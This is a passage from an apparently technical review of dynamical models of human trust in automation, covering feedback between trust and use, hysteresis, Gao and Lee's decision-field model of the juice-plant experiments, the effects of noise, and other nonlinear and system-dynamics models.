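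The breaking point also depends on the person. With a self-confidence of 0.4, the upper level of trust lasts until *A* falls to about 0.65, but with 0.6 it disappears at about 0.89. Lee and See report that trust seems to fall quite rapidly once reliability drops below some point, and that estimates of this point range from 60% to 90% depending on the system. The model's *A* is not a reliability percentage, so the similar range doesn't confirm the model. But the variation with self-confidence does suggest that researchers shouldn't expect to find one critical reliability for everyone. A group's average trust could also decline smoothly even if each member's trust collapsed abruptly, because the collapses would happen at different times.

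### Seeing results without relying on them

In the model so far, the automation is entirely mode-dependent. Now let the person see its results on a share *q* of the occasions when they don't use it. A display might show what the controller would have done and how that would have turned out. The weight on *A* in the trust equation is then no longer *r* but

*q* + (1 − *q*) *r*

With *q* = 0, this is the original model. With *q* = 1, it becomes the ordinary linear model for mode-independent automation. The person always sees the results, so use doesn't affect the input, and trust goes to *A* from any starting point.

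The lower level disappears well before visibility is complete. At *A* = 0.9 and *k* = 10, showing the results on 10% of unused occasions raises the lower level from 0.12 to 0.22. Once *q* exceeds about 0.16, the lower level vanishes, and even the most distrustful person's trust rises to nearly 0.9. At first they still run the plant by hand nearly all the time, but they see the controller succeed on about one occasion in six, and eventually this leads them to try it.

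Partial visibility also makes a collapse reversible. With *q* = 0.2, trust collapses when *A* falls below about 0.74 and returns when a repair raises *A* above about 0.83. Between those two values, the level of trust depends on its history, so there is still hysteresis.

*Why So Cynical?*, a 2010 study by the psychologists Fetchenhauer and Dunning, tested something close to the difference between *q* = 0 and *q* = 1. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They greatly underestimated how many of the strangers were trustworthy, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Participants who learned how every stranger would have behaved were less cynical than those who learned this only about the strangers they trusted. This supports the low side of the loop, though for trust in people rather than machines. Participants who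 got no feedback were also more cynical than those who got it every time, so some of the cynicism was there before any learning.

Other people can supply the missing experience. *Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell's summary of the research, points out that friends and bosses expose people to activities they would otherwise have avoided. In the model, a supervisor who makes an operator use the controller one day in six has much the same effect as a display with *q* = 0.16. Reputation changes *B* instead. Showing results on a share *q* of unused occasions is mathematically the same as raising *B* by *q*(*A* − *B*), so the lower level also disappears if *B* rises from 0.1 to about 0.23. Lee and See describe a study in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, and gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. This shows that hearsay can change behaviour even when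 it is inaccurate.

Some of these remedies are riskier than others. Denrell and March warn that protecting people against giving up too early makes them more likely to persist with options that really are bad. A supervisor who enforces use creates this risk, because the operator has to rely on the controller before anyone knows whether it is reliable. A display avoids most of this risk because the operator can watch the controller fail without suffering the consequences. But a display works only if operators take in what it shows. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates the question of whether repeated evidence changes people's reported beliefs about an AI system at all from the question of how far it changes them. If operators register only half of what a display shows, it has to show results on about 32% of the unused occasions to have the same effect as 16% would if they registered everything.

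### Where the nonlinearity comes from

The trust equation is linear in *T* for any fixed *r*. If a supervisor decided in advance that someone would use the machine on 70% of occasions, that person's trust would approach a single level, 0.7*A* + 0.3*B*. People in this model average their experience, as they do in the juice plant equation, without overreacting to failures or ignoring evidence that contradicts their opinion. The two levels arise because the choice to use the machine is a steep function of trust, and that choice determines which experiences go into the average.

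Biologists have a general version of this result. *Ultrasensitive response motifs*, a review of signalling in cells, explains that two mutually reinforcing quantities can have two stable states if at least one responds to the other along a steep S-shaped curve, even if the other response is a straight line. Trust and use fit this description because the choice to use automation follows an S-shaped curve as trust increases, while the trust learned from using it follows a straight line.

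Trust can have two stable levels even if a first-order linear equation describes how it responds to experience, because that response is only half of the loop. The linear finding is sometimes taken as evidence against two stable levels. An experiment removes the other half of the loop if it fixes how often people use the automation or always shows them the outcome.

### What has to be true

The most doubtful assumption is that use rises steeply with trust. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of people who supervised an autonomous system, participants' ratings of their reliance rose gradually with their ratings of trust, and a straight line described the relationship well. If use equalled trust, with *r* = *T*, the model would have a single equilibrium at 0.5. The evidence isn't decisive, because the ratings were self-reports and not records of what people did. Pooling people can also hide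 steep choices, because if each person switches abruptly but at a different level of trust, the share who rely on the system will rise gradually. In Gao and Lee's model, a steep choice follows from the way preferences build up between decisions, so it isn't a separate assumption.

The loop also needs something to pull trust down when the machine is off. Suppose that trust simply stays where it is on unused occasions, as in a tally that nobody adds to. The equation becomes

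d*T*/d*t* = *s* · *r* · (*A* − *T*)

and the only equilibrium is at *A*. A distrustful person still uses the machine occasionally, and each time their trust moves up a little. From 0.12, with *s* = 0.1 per trial and *k* = 10, trust takes about 70 trials to reach 0.5, compared with about seven for someone who uses the machine every time. So the distrust lasts ten times longer but isn't stable. If the person never uses the machine once their trust is below a cutoff, they stay forever at whatever level they had reached when they stopped. That is the hot stove effect in its purest form, and it would leave low ratings spread out below the cutoff instead of gathering them in a peak. A sharp lower peak is better evidence for a belief like *B*, to which different people return.

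The model also assumes that use reveals how well the machine performs, which is reasonable for a pump but less so for a chatbot. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the correct answers after each round and adjusted their reliance on a language model's advice to its accuracy within a few rounds. A second experiment removed this feedback because it may be rare in real life. People mostly ask language models about things they don't know, and the results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. For such systems, *A* measures how good the answers seem. Trust could then have an upper stable level that depends little on accuracy, and someone who uses the system constantly may be no better informed than someone who avoids it.

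Finally, the conditions have to stay constant for trust to have two stable levels. Biswas simulated 400 people with her version of the loop and raised the strength of the feedback well past the threshold of 4. Groups that started with low trust still reached the same level as groups that started with high trust, without any hysteresis. She attributes this to differences between people, random variation, and changes in the drawbacks and benefits of checking as people learned. Her loop connects people to one another, so individual differences interfere with it in a way they wouldn't with a loop inside one person. But tasks also vary in difficulty for a single operator, and an operator's self-confidence changes with practice, so satisfying the formula on average may not be enough to produce two stable levels.

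### What random noise does

Trust also fluctuates for reasons outside the model, such as a lucky run or a bad night's sleep. With two stable levels, these fluctuations determine where people near the ridge end up. Identical operators who all start at 0.5 will divide about equally between the two valleys, so the split doesn't require any initial difference between them.

Noise also means that neither level is permanent. Forgoston and Moore (2017) explain in *A primer on noise-induced transitions in applied dynamical systems* that even weak noise occasionally moves a system from one stable state to another. *Noise-induced transitions between coexisting limit cycles beyond saddle-node bifurcations* (2026) gives the standard rule of thumb that the average wait grows exponentially with the depth of the valley divided by the square of the noise strength.

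Suppose the model has *k* = 10, *A* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1 per trial, with enough noise to give trust a standard deviation of 0.05 if there were no feedback. The same kind of approximation gives an average wait of over two million trials before a person crosses from one level to the other. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the wait is about a thousand trials. With much more noise than that, people cross too often to be described as settled at either level.

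Trust is equally likely to switch levels in either direction here only because the example is symmetrical. If *A* is 0.85 and the scatter is 0.05, trust takes roughly ten thousand trials to fall out of the upper level and about ten million to climb out of the lower one. After enough trials, nearly everyone would be distrustful, even though the machine is still good.

In a simulation of a physical system with two stable states, the 2026 study found that even a run of a million time units was too short for the balance between the states to reach its long-run value. The two peaks mostly reflected where the simulated cases had started. An experiment on trust lasts a few hundred trials at most, so if trust has two stable levels and little noise, the sizes of the high and low groups will depend mainly on first impressions and early luck.

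Modest noise makes two stable levels easier to distinguish from a merely steep choice. *The stochastic behavior of a molecular switching circuit with feedback* describes how a steep switch "chatters" when its input fluctuates around the switching point, while a bistable switch has separate thresholds for turning on and off, so small fluctuations don't flip it. An operator who can always see how the controller performs, and who trusts it about as much as they trust themselves, will keep switching it on and off as their trust fluctuates. In the closed loop, where trust and use feed each other, an operator will use the controller nearly always or hardly ever, and an ordinary run of good or bad luck won't change that.

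## How does the model of Gao and Lee produce all-or-none use?

The minimal model above assumes a steep choice curve, which is why people in it end up using the machine nearly always or hardly ever. Gao and Lee instead get all-or-none use from a psychological theory of how people decide. In their model, an operator's preference drifts between automatic and manual control, and the operator switches only once that preference has moved some distance past neutral.

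### Decision field theory

The model builds on decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend proposed in *Decision Field Theory* (1993) to explain choice under uncertainty. A person deciding between options thinks of one possible outcome, then another. Each thought favours one of the options, these effects add up to a preference, and the person chooses when the preference reaches a threshold.

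Gao and Lee illustrate this with invented payoffs. Automatic control gains 500 if the manual controls have a fault and loses 500 if the automation has one. Manual control gains 200 if the automation has a fault and loses 200 if the manual controls do. Someone who gives 60% of their attention to a manual fault and 40% to an automation fault values automatic control at 100 and manual control at −40, so automatic control leads by 140. If they then think only of an automation fault, manual control leads by 700.

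A higher threshold makes decisions slower but better. Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, calculate an example with two options, one better on average. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 raises the chance of choosing the better option from 58% to 69%, but the decision takes six times as long.

Preference *P* follows a linear rule:

*P*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) *P*(*n*−1) + *d* + noise

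Here *d* is the average advantage of automatic control, *s* sets how fast old thoughts fade, and the noise comes from wandering attention.

The original theory covers a single decision, but a plant operator decides repeatedly, and each choice affects what they see next. Gao and Lee therefore multiplied *d* by *s*, so that preference settles at the true difference between the options, and let the results of each decision alter the beliefs used in the next.

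### From capability to control

The extended model starts with two capabilities, that of the automation (*C*ₐ) and that of the person running the plant by hand (*C*ₘ). The operator has a belief *B* about each. When they can see the capability *C* in question, the belief moves towards it:

*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n*−1) + [*C*(*n*−1) − *B*(*n*−1)] / *b*₁

When they can't see it, the belief moves back towards its starting value:

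*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n*−1) + [*B*(0) − *B*(*n*−1)] / *b*₀

When *b*₁ = 1, the display is perfectly clear and belief equals the latest capability. When *b*₁ = 10, each step closes only a tenth of the gap between them. When *b*₀ = 1, people revert to their first opinion at once, and when *b*₀ is very large, they keep their latest one.

Trust *T* and self-confidence *S* then follow the first-order equation from the simpler models, with these beliefs as inputs:

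*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) *T*(*n*−1) + *s* · *B*ₐ(*n*) + noise

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) *S*(*n*−1) + *s* · *B*ₘ(*n*) + noise

Preference is trust minus self-confidence, *P* = *T* − *S*. An operator in automatic control switches to manual when *P* falls below −θ, and one in manual control switches to automatic when *P* rises above +θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator keeps the current mode.

The model's other two parameters, besides *b*₁, *b*₀, *s* and θ, are σ², the variance of the noise, and *z*, the operator's preference before seeing anything. Gao and Lee expect θ to be higher when the decision is important, complex or risky.

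The comparison of trust with self-confidence comes from Lee and Moray's work in the 1990s. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) still uses it as the basis for hypotheses about when people delegate to AI, even in decisions as simple as whether to accept a suggested line of code. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* argues, however, that trust and self-confidence are probably not independent. The extended model gives them independent noise. If they tend to rise and fall together, their difference fluctuates less than the model assumes, and operators should switch less often.

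### One operator through a fault and a repair

Suppose an operator has a steady self-confidence of 0.5 and the automation's capability is 0.9. A fault lowers the capability to 0.1 for five steps, and then someone repairs the fault. The values in the table are for *b*₁ = 2, *s* = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, with no noise and with the automation's performance visible to the operator in both modes.

| Step | Capability seen | Belief | Trust | Preference | Control |
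|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.40 | automatic |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | automatic |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 | automatic |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 | automatic |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.25 | automatic |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.31 | manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.35 | −0.15 | manual |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.53 | +0.03 | manual |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.67 | +0.17 | manual |
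| 9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.76 | +0.26 | manual |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | +0.32 | automatic |

Trust is below self-confidence by step 3, but the operator doesn't take over until step 5. After the repair, trust is back above self-confidence by step 7, but the operator doesn't return to automatic control until step 10. Trust is 0.35 at both step 3 and step 6, yet the operator is using the automation at step 3 and running the plant by hand at step 6. So at the same level of trust, the operator may use the automation fully or not at all, depending on what they were doing before.

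### The juice plant again

Gao and Lee tested the model on an earlier experiment by See, who wrote the 2004 review with Lee. Twenty-four people each ran a newer version of the simulated juice plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. The first day had six trials without faults. The second and third days each had six more, followed by ten with faults that grew larger from trial to trial. The faults affected automatic control on one of these days and manual control on the other, and half the participants had the automatic faults first. Half of all participants heard a continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant, and the other half heard meaningless noise.

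Every trial began in automatic control, and participants could switch whenever they liked. They nearly always spent the whole trial in one mode. More of them switched to manual control as the faults in the automatic control grew.

To reproduce this, Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over the last 28 trials. For each trial, they compared the share of simulated operators at each level of use with the share of participants at that level. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four combinations of sound and fault order. Each combination had only six participants, so one participant switching to another level of use moved the observed shares by 17 percentage points.

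The model's trust also correlated with the participants' ratings, at 0.89 or 0.90 when the manual faults came first and 0.73 when the automatic faults did. But Gao and Lee used the average rating of six people, which can't show whether the individual ratings formed two groups. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that use was all-or-none within a trial, but this analysis provides no evidence that trust was bimodal.

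### Which parameters matter

Gao and Lee also varied one parameter at a time to see how the fit changed. They did this for participants who heard the sound and had the manual faults first. For this group, the chosen values accounted for 79% of the variance.

| Parameter | Chosen value | Variance accounted for at other values |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₁, how poorly the display conveys capability | 2 | 80% at 1, 35% at 100 |
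| *b*₀, how slowly an unseen capability reverts to first opinion | 50 | little change between 1 and 10 billion |
| *s*, how fast trust and self-confidence respond | 0.5 | 38% at 0, 77% at 1 |
| σ, size of the noise | 0.1 | 48% at 0, 65% at 1 |
| θ, threshold for switching | 0.27 | 6% at 0, 4% at 0.7 |
| *z*, initial preference for automatic control | 0.3 | 75% at −0.8, 77% at 0, 29% at 0.8 |

The threshold, θ, matters most. With θ = 0, the simulated operators switched back and forth within a trial, which the participants rarely did. With θ = 0.7, the simulated operators never abandoned their first choice.

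The inertia of trust has little effect on the model's fit. At *s* = 1, where trust has no inertia, the model still accounts for 77% of the variance. Gao and Lee took *s* = 0.5 from Lee and Moray's earlier work on trust ratings, and the data on use provide little evidence for that value over others.

At *s* = 0 the simulated operators ignore the faults and choose at random, yet the model still accounts for 38%, probably because almost nobody was at a middling level of use in any trial. A model that puts everyone at 0% or 100% matches that empty middle even if it has the wrong people at each end. So a good part of the headline 79% may reflect the U-shape of the data and be little help in explaining why people switched when they did.

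The effect of *z* is lopsided because participants always saw how the automation was doing, but could learn how well they ran the plant only by running it. Gao and Lee therefore treated information about the automation as mode-independent, since every trial started in automatic control, and information about manual control as mode-dependent. A poor opinion of the automation was soon corrected, while someone with a poor opinion of their own skill might never find out that it was wrong. This is the hot stove effect in reverse, because it keeps people using the automation.

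### Noise and the threshold

The threshold is necessary only because the model has noise. Without noise, an operator with θ = 0 would already show all-or-none use, because they would use whichever mode they currently preferred and switch only when trust rose above or fell below self-confidence. But all 100 simulated operators share the same parameters, so without noise they would all switch at the same moment, and the participants did not. Noise spreads the switches out, and the threshold stops the noise from making each operator switch back and forth.

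If the two modes are equally good, *s* = 0.5, and σ = 0.1, then preference fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.16. On average, an operator with θ = 0 switches every third step, one with θ = 0.27 roughly every thirtieth step, and one with θ = 0.7 less than once in 100,000 steps.

These figures correct what looks like a misprint. Gao and Lee give the variance, σ², as 0.1 and calculate the threshold as 1.9 × √(2σ²) = 0.27. With a variance of 0.1, the formula gives 0.85. It gives 0.27 if 0.1 is the standard deviation, which makes the variance 0.01. Their high threshold, 5 × √(2σ²) = 0.7, also requires a variance of 0.01. With a variance of 0.1, operators with a threshold of 0.7 would still switch about every twenty steps, but Gao and Lee report that these operators' first decision became permanent. Anyone who rebuilds the model from the printed variance and threshold will get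 operators who switch much more often than the originals.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated operators differ only because of noise, so chance determines which of them are in manual control on a given trial. Among the real participants, the same few people may have preferred manual control throughout. The fit can't show whether this happened, because it compares how many people were at each level of use in each trial without tracking individuals across trials.

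### The logistic curve

When Gao and Lee plotted the simulated operators' use of automatic control against trust minus self-confidence, the points fell on an S-shaped logistic curve (*R*² = 0.97):

use = 100% / (1 + exp(−5.13 (*P* + 0.09)))

In the model, operators whose trust equals their self-confidence use automatic control 61% of the time. They use it 95% of the time if their trust is 0.5 higher, and 11% if it is 0.5 lower. Earlier experiments with real operators found the same type of curve, but the value of 0.97 measures how well the formula fits the model's output, not data from participants.

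The curve has the same form as the choice curve in the minimal model, with *k* = 5.13. In the minimal model, trust has two stable levels only if *k*(*A* − *B*) is above 4. With this *k*, the experience people get from using the machine (*A*) would have to exceed the belief they return to without it (*B*) by at least 0.78, which is most of the scale, so two stable levels would be rare.

That underestimates the feedback, however, because the curve is an average over many operators and moments. At a given preference, each simulated operator is fully in one mode or the other, rather than using the automation 61% of the time. When the preference is between −0.27 and +0.27, the mode depends on the operator's past.

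### After the repair

The simulation most relevant to distrust compares mode-independent automation, like an air traffic controller's radar, with mode-dependent automation, like the sorting function of a photocopier. In both versions, Gao and Lee kept the person's manual capability constant and always visible. The automation was better than the person when it worked and worse when it had a fault.

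Both groups gave up the automation at the same rate during the fault, because they were still using it and saw the same failures. After the repair, inertia kept both groups in manual control for a while, but those who could see that the automation had recovered returned to it, while the others were much more likely to stay with manual control.

Gao and Lee suggest that this could explain why trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's juice plant, while people in studies by Riley and by Parasuraman and colleagues went back to automation as soon as it recovered. The explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and no participant in these studies used both kinds of automation on the same task. See's data don't test the explanation either, because each trial started in automatic control, which let every participant observe the automation again.

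How long the operators stay away depends on what they believed at the start. Take the operator from the table, now with mode-dependent automation and *b*₀ = 50, who has just switched to manual control at step 5. The repair is invisible to them. Their belief rises only because it drifts back towards its initial value, by a fiftieth of the gap at each step. If they started with a belief of 0.9, they return to automatic control after about 90 steps, compared with five when they could see the repair. (With the noise included, a lucky fluctuation usually brings them back after roughly 40.)

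If the operators' initial belief was 0.6, their preference rises only to 0.1, which is below the threshold, so without noise they never return to automatic control. Gao and Lee's simulation can therefore produce either a long delay or a permanent loss, and the two look much the same in a plot that ends soon after the repair. The simulated operators start with a bias towards automatic control, which makes a delay more likely.

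### One level of trust or two?

Trust follows a linear rule in Gao and Lee's model, so Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, class it as linear, with continuous trust and on-off reliance. Their own model of drivers produces all-or-none use even though use has no effect on trust, so a sharp split in use is not evidence of a feedback loop. In their model, trust, perceived risk and workload each follow a first-order equation, and the driver uses the automation if trust is above one threshold, risk is below another or workload is above a third. They fitted the model to 16 people who drove a simulated car through construction zones, and it described several of them well.

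With mode-independent automation, the extended model also gives each person one level of trust, because trust settles at *C*ₐ in either mode. Two levels of use are still possible. If the automation's capability is 0.6 and the person's is 0.5, preference settles at 0.1, which is between the thresholds, so without noise an operator stays in whichever mode they are in. One operator can therefore use the automation all the time and another never use it, even though both have a trust of 0.6.

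Mode-dependent automation can give the same person two levels of trust. In automatic control, trust settles at *C*ₐ. In manual control, it settles at the initial belief, *B*ₐ(0). If manual capability is always visible and there is no noise, both last as long as

*C*ₐ > *C*ₘ − θ and *B*ₐ(0) < *C*ₘ + θ

The first condition means that the automation is good enough to keep its users, and the second that the initial belief is too low to bring non-users back. With *C*ₐ = 0.9, *C*ₘ = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, trust can settle at two levels if the initial belief is below 0.77. Someone whose initial belief was 0.1 can settle at a trust of 0.9 or 0.1, which is almost what the minimal model gives. *B*ₐ(0) has the same role as *B* in the minimal model, and the pair of thresholds replaces that model's steep curve.

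Noise narrows this range. With σ = 0.1, an operator whose initial belief was 0.6 would cross the upper threshold by chance about a dozen steps after their belief had recovered, so the lower level would hardly be noticeable. With an initial belief of 0.1, the crossing would take around 50,000 steps on average. In practice, the model therefore has two levels of trust only for people who thought poorly of the automation before they used it.

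### How much the fit proves

Gao and Lee warn that a close fit is not a sufficient test of their model and call for data from a wider range of tasks. They cite *How persuasive is a good fit?*, in which Roberts and Pashler point out that a good fit does not show how flexible the theory is, how variable the data are or whether other outcomes were ever likely, all of which readers need to know to judge how much the fit should change their minds.

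The extended model is reasonably constrained. It has five free parameters, because θ depends on σ, and some settings fit the data very badly. But Gao and Lee tuned the parameters on the same data they used to report the fit, and they compared their model with others only in words. They also gave the model the timing and size of every fault. A much simpler rule, in which people use whichever mode has worked better lately and are slow to switch, might have fit as well.

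The measure of capability is another weak point. In the juice plant, the faults determined capability, but Gao and Lee acknowledge that a single number would be hard to estimate for a complex system. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues are more optimistic that the model could apply to other tasks, because it relies on general quantities such as belief, trust and self-confidence. To test the model's account of distrust, an experimenter would have to hide the automation's performance from people who had switched it off, repair it without telling them, and leave them in manual control long enough to see whether they ever switched it back on.

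## Which other nonlinear models have been proposed, and do they have two stable levels?

Gao and Lee's model gives one person two levels of trust only under narrow conditions. Researchers have proposed many other nonlinear models, but few have two stable levels of trust. In most, trust responds unevenly to performance, or there is feedback but trust still settles at one level. The model that comes closest to the idea shows two levels on a diagram but has no equation that produces them.

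### Uneven responses to experience

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe an early proposal by Muir, who defined trust as the sum of three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that the machine will perform competently, and that it will meet its responsibilities. Muir then suggested a regression that also multiplies these expectations together, so that competence could count for little if the person expects the machine to be used irresponsibly. This model is nonlinear but has no dynamics, because the same expectations always give the same trust, whatever happened before.

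*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) adds memory with a switched linear model, in which trust follows one of several linear equations at each step. Trust can therefore fall faster than it rises, and each equation remains easy to interpret. The model has separate coefficients for each supervisor.

Suppose a success closes 10% of the gap between trust and 1, while a failure removes 40% of trust. With a machine that succeeds 80% of the time, the average gain equals the average loss when trust is 0.5. Trust tends to fall when it is above 0.5 and rise when it is below, so everyone with these coefficients ends up fluctuating around 0.5. The larger effect of failures lowers the level around which trust settles, but it doesn't create a second one.

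Each person could have two stable levels of trust if trust itself determined which equation applied. For example, trust above 0.5 might move towards 0.8 and trust below 0.5 towards 0.2, perhaps because trusting people excuse failures and distrustful people dismiss successes. But if only the machine's performance determines which equation applies, steady performance keeps the same equation in use, and trust moves towards a single level.

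### A network that learns to stop watching

Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, modeled how well people monitor a machine, which is related to trust but not the same. A connectionist model is a network of simple units that learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between them. The units usually respond to their inputs along an S-shaped curve, which makes such networks nonlinear.

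Complacency here means that people monitor less well once automation has taken over a task. A network could learn this. While the automation works, doing nothing has no bad consequences, so the tendency to do nothing grows stronger. When the person runs the task by hand again, they have to respond to events, and the connections that support responding recover.

Farrell and Lewandowsky showed that their model explains several established findings, including complacency itself and the effects of task complexity, variable reliability, and handing control back to the operator from time to time.

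None of these findings requires two stable levels. If monitoring had two, a long enough spell of manual control could move an operator to the upper one, and they would stay there after the automation came back on. The remedy in the experiments is to return control intermittently, which suggests that monitoring drifts back down between spells, as it would if each mode of control had only one stable level. This isn't conclusive, because the manual spells may have been too short to move anyone to the upper level.

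### A hysteresis cycle borrowed from magnets

Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, come closest to proposing two stable levels of trust. They start from how iron responds to a magnetic field. Iron becomes magnetised as the field grows and stays partly magnetised when the field is removed. Its magnetisation reverses only under a strong enough opposite field. With no field, the same piece of iron can therefore be magnetised in either direction, depending on its history.

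In their version, trust replaces magnetisation, and the field becomes the accumulated effect of interactions in which the system did or didn't meet the person's expectations. Trust starts at the origin of the diagram and never returns there, because the first interactions permanently change what the person expects. The cycle runs between calibrated trust, the level that suits what the system can do, and distrust, where the person rejects the system. The path down is steeper than the path up because bad experiences affect trust more than good ones.

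The cycle also has inertia, which grows the longer someone stays at high or low trust. Someone who has trusted a system for months can keep trusting it after it performs poorly, and long-held distrust can likewise persist after good performance. Unrein and colleagues support this with Desai's finding that errors at the start of an interaction change trust more than errors after long use.

That finding doesn't require a hysteresis cycle, because failures also matter less after long experience in Guo and Yang's tally, which has only one endpoint. When a person with a long history of distrust starts to see good performance, trust begins to rise at once in the tally, though slowly, whereas in the cycle it stays the same for a while and then rises.

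Trust eventually rises in the cycle, so distrust is a stable level only in a limited sense. Unrein and colleagues consider operators who must keep working with the system. These operators continue to see it perform well, which can restore their trust. If the system keeps meeting expectations, calibrated trust is the only lasting outcome. Two levels could coexist only if met and unmet expectations roughly cancelled out. This account differs from the one in which distrust lasts because people who switch the machine off never see it improve.

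Another difficulty is that Unrein and colleagues count an expectation as met whenever the system does at least as well as the person anticipated, whether or not the anticipation was sensible. If an operator has learned to expect a failure in every third trial, a controller that fails that often meets their expectations, and their trust should rise. Lower expectations would therefore tend to move the operator out of distrust even if the machine stayed bad. Unrein and colleagues plan to add knowledge and overtrust to the model, and they would need to settle this point as well.

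They present the cycle as a diagram, without equations or data, so it can't predict how many good interactions a distrustful operator needs to regain trust, and almost any slow recovery would fit it. They also expect the curves to vary from person to person. A general tendency to trust would change the first rise or fall, and people who expect high reliability may respond more to change and so have less inertia.

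### Simulated feedback loops

System dynamics is a simulation method that represents a process as quantities that build up or drain away, linked by feedback loops. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it. A model can contain reinforcing loops and still have only one stable level.

*Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI*, a 2026 simulation, builds on a standard pattern called Limits to Success, in which growth drives more growth until something limits it. Perceived performance, emotional responses and use of the AI reinforce one another, so trust rises at first. Later, users get used to the emotional effect, feel more distant from the AI, and run into constraints related to bias. Trust then levels off or declines, even if the system's performance hasn't changed.

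The simplest equation with this kind of rise and plateau is the logistic curve,

d*T*/d*t* = *g* *T* (1 − *T*/*K*)

where *g* is the strength of the reinforcing loop and *K* is the plateau. (The simulation itself has more variables.) Let *K* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.1 per conversation, and take two users whose trust starts at 0.05 and 0.20. After 20 conversations their trust is 0.26 and 0.57, so the gap between them has doubled. After 60 conversations it is down to about 0.02. Both are approaching 0.8, and anyone who measured trust only at the twentieth conversation could easily mistake this for a lasting split.

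The equation has no second stable level because trust grows from any level above zero. Nothing in it pulls low trust down the way the belief *B* does in the minimal feedback model.

Supervising ships involves similar loops with higher stakes. Poornikoo's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Perspective on Human-Automation Interaction (HAI)* (2024), describes control centres on shore where one operator watches several autonomous ships, possibly in different seas. Poornikoo chose simulation partly because studying failures on real ships would be dangerous and expensive. In *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues simulated how such an operator's trust grows, deteriorates and recovers. In the simulations, initial trust and the match between expectations and performance were both crucial, and early faults damaged trust more than later faults of the same size.

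Two stable levels would produce a strong effect of initial trust, but the logistic equation also produces this effect early on. Running the simulation from high and low initial trust, under constant conditions until trust stops changing, would distinguish the two explanations.

Poornikoo and colleagues also tested part of the model on 30 people. After a malfunction, participants' trust in the automation and their perception of its reliability fell significantly, and their monitoring changed. The result supports the model, but nearly every model of trust, including the equation for the juice plant, predicts a drop after a malfunction. The result therefore provides little evidence about the feedback loops that would distinguish this model from the linear ones.

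*A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* ties its model more closely to data, calibrating and evaluating it on 33 people who supervised a swarm of simulated robots with an automated aid. Trust depends on the aid's speed and reliability, and on how much weight the person gives to each. Differences in these weights could produce lasting differences in trust without two stable levels. If an aid scored 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for reliability, someone who put 80% of the weight on speed would value it at 0.82, and someone who put 80% on reliability would value it at 0.58. More experience with the aid wouldn't remove this difference.

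Whether trust collapses can depend on how a model defines a successful interaction. *Synergy Over Spiral* (2025) simulates a person picking warehouse orders with a collaborative robot. In the first version, an interaction succeeded if the person's effort matched the robot's level of help. The simulated person sensibly saved energy when the robot helped, but the model counted this as a failure, and trust collapsed. The second version counted an interaction as a success if the robot reduced the person's fatigue, and trust rose to a high, stable level.

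These outcomes come from two different rules, so they aren't two stable levels of one process. In a later version, trust did recover poorly from severe disruptions, as one would expect if it had been pushed past a threshold between two stable levels. But slow recovery towards a single level would look the same at first.

### Loops that run through other people

Biswas does derive two stable levels, though for the share of a population that uses AI answers without checking them. In the simplified version of that model, the share *u* satisfies

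*u* = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(*su* − *c*)))

where θ is how decisively people choose the better option, *s* is how much more attractive unchecked use becomes when others do it, and *c* is the advantage of being careful. The threshold of 4 applies here to θ*s*, and *c* must also lie within a band. With θ = 10 and *s* = 0.6, the band runs from about 0.26 to 0.34. With θ = 30, the band widens to between 0.13 and 0.47.

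In the full simulation, which had no hysteresis, the share of answers that people checked fell smoothly from 29% to 0.2% as *s* rose from 0 to 0.6. Biswas therefore expects overreliance to build up gradually in practice, which would make it harder to notice than a sudden jump. She did not calibrate the model to data, so the smooth decline is a prediction.

Trust can also collapse without a second stable level. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models public trust in AI that makes decisions about matters such as welfare. In the model, each person's trust is a linear combination of other people's trust, their own initial trust and the effect of recent controversies. Low trust makes controversies more intense, and controversies set off further controversies.

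Lai and colleagues show that trust is resilient if the spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which a small disturbance is multiplied at each step. For example, in a version with one person, trust and controversy might each carry over 60% of any disturbance to the next step. If each also passes 30% of its disturbance to the other, the factor is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and a scandal's effect eventually shrinks by a tenth per step. If each passes on 50%, the factor is 1.1, and the effect grows by a tenth per step.

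In the second case the equilibrium still exists but is no longer stable, so if trust drops slightly below it, trust keeps falling. The equations for this small example have no other stable equilibrium where trust could settle. Trust would stop falling only at the bottom of the scale, so any lower level would come from the limits of the scale.

### Switching as a phase transition

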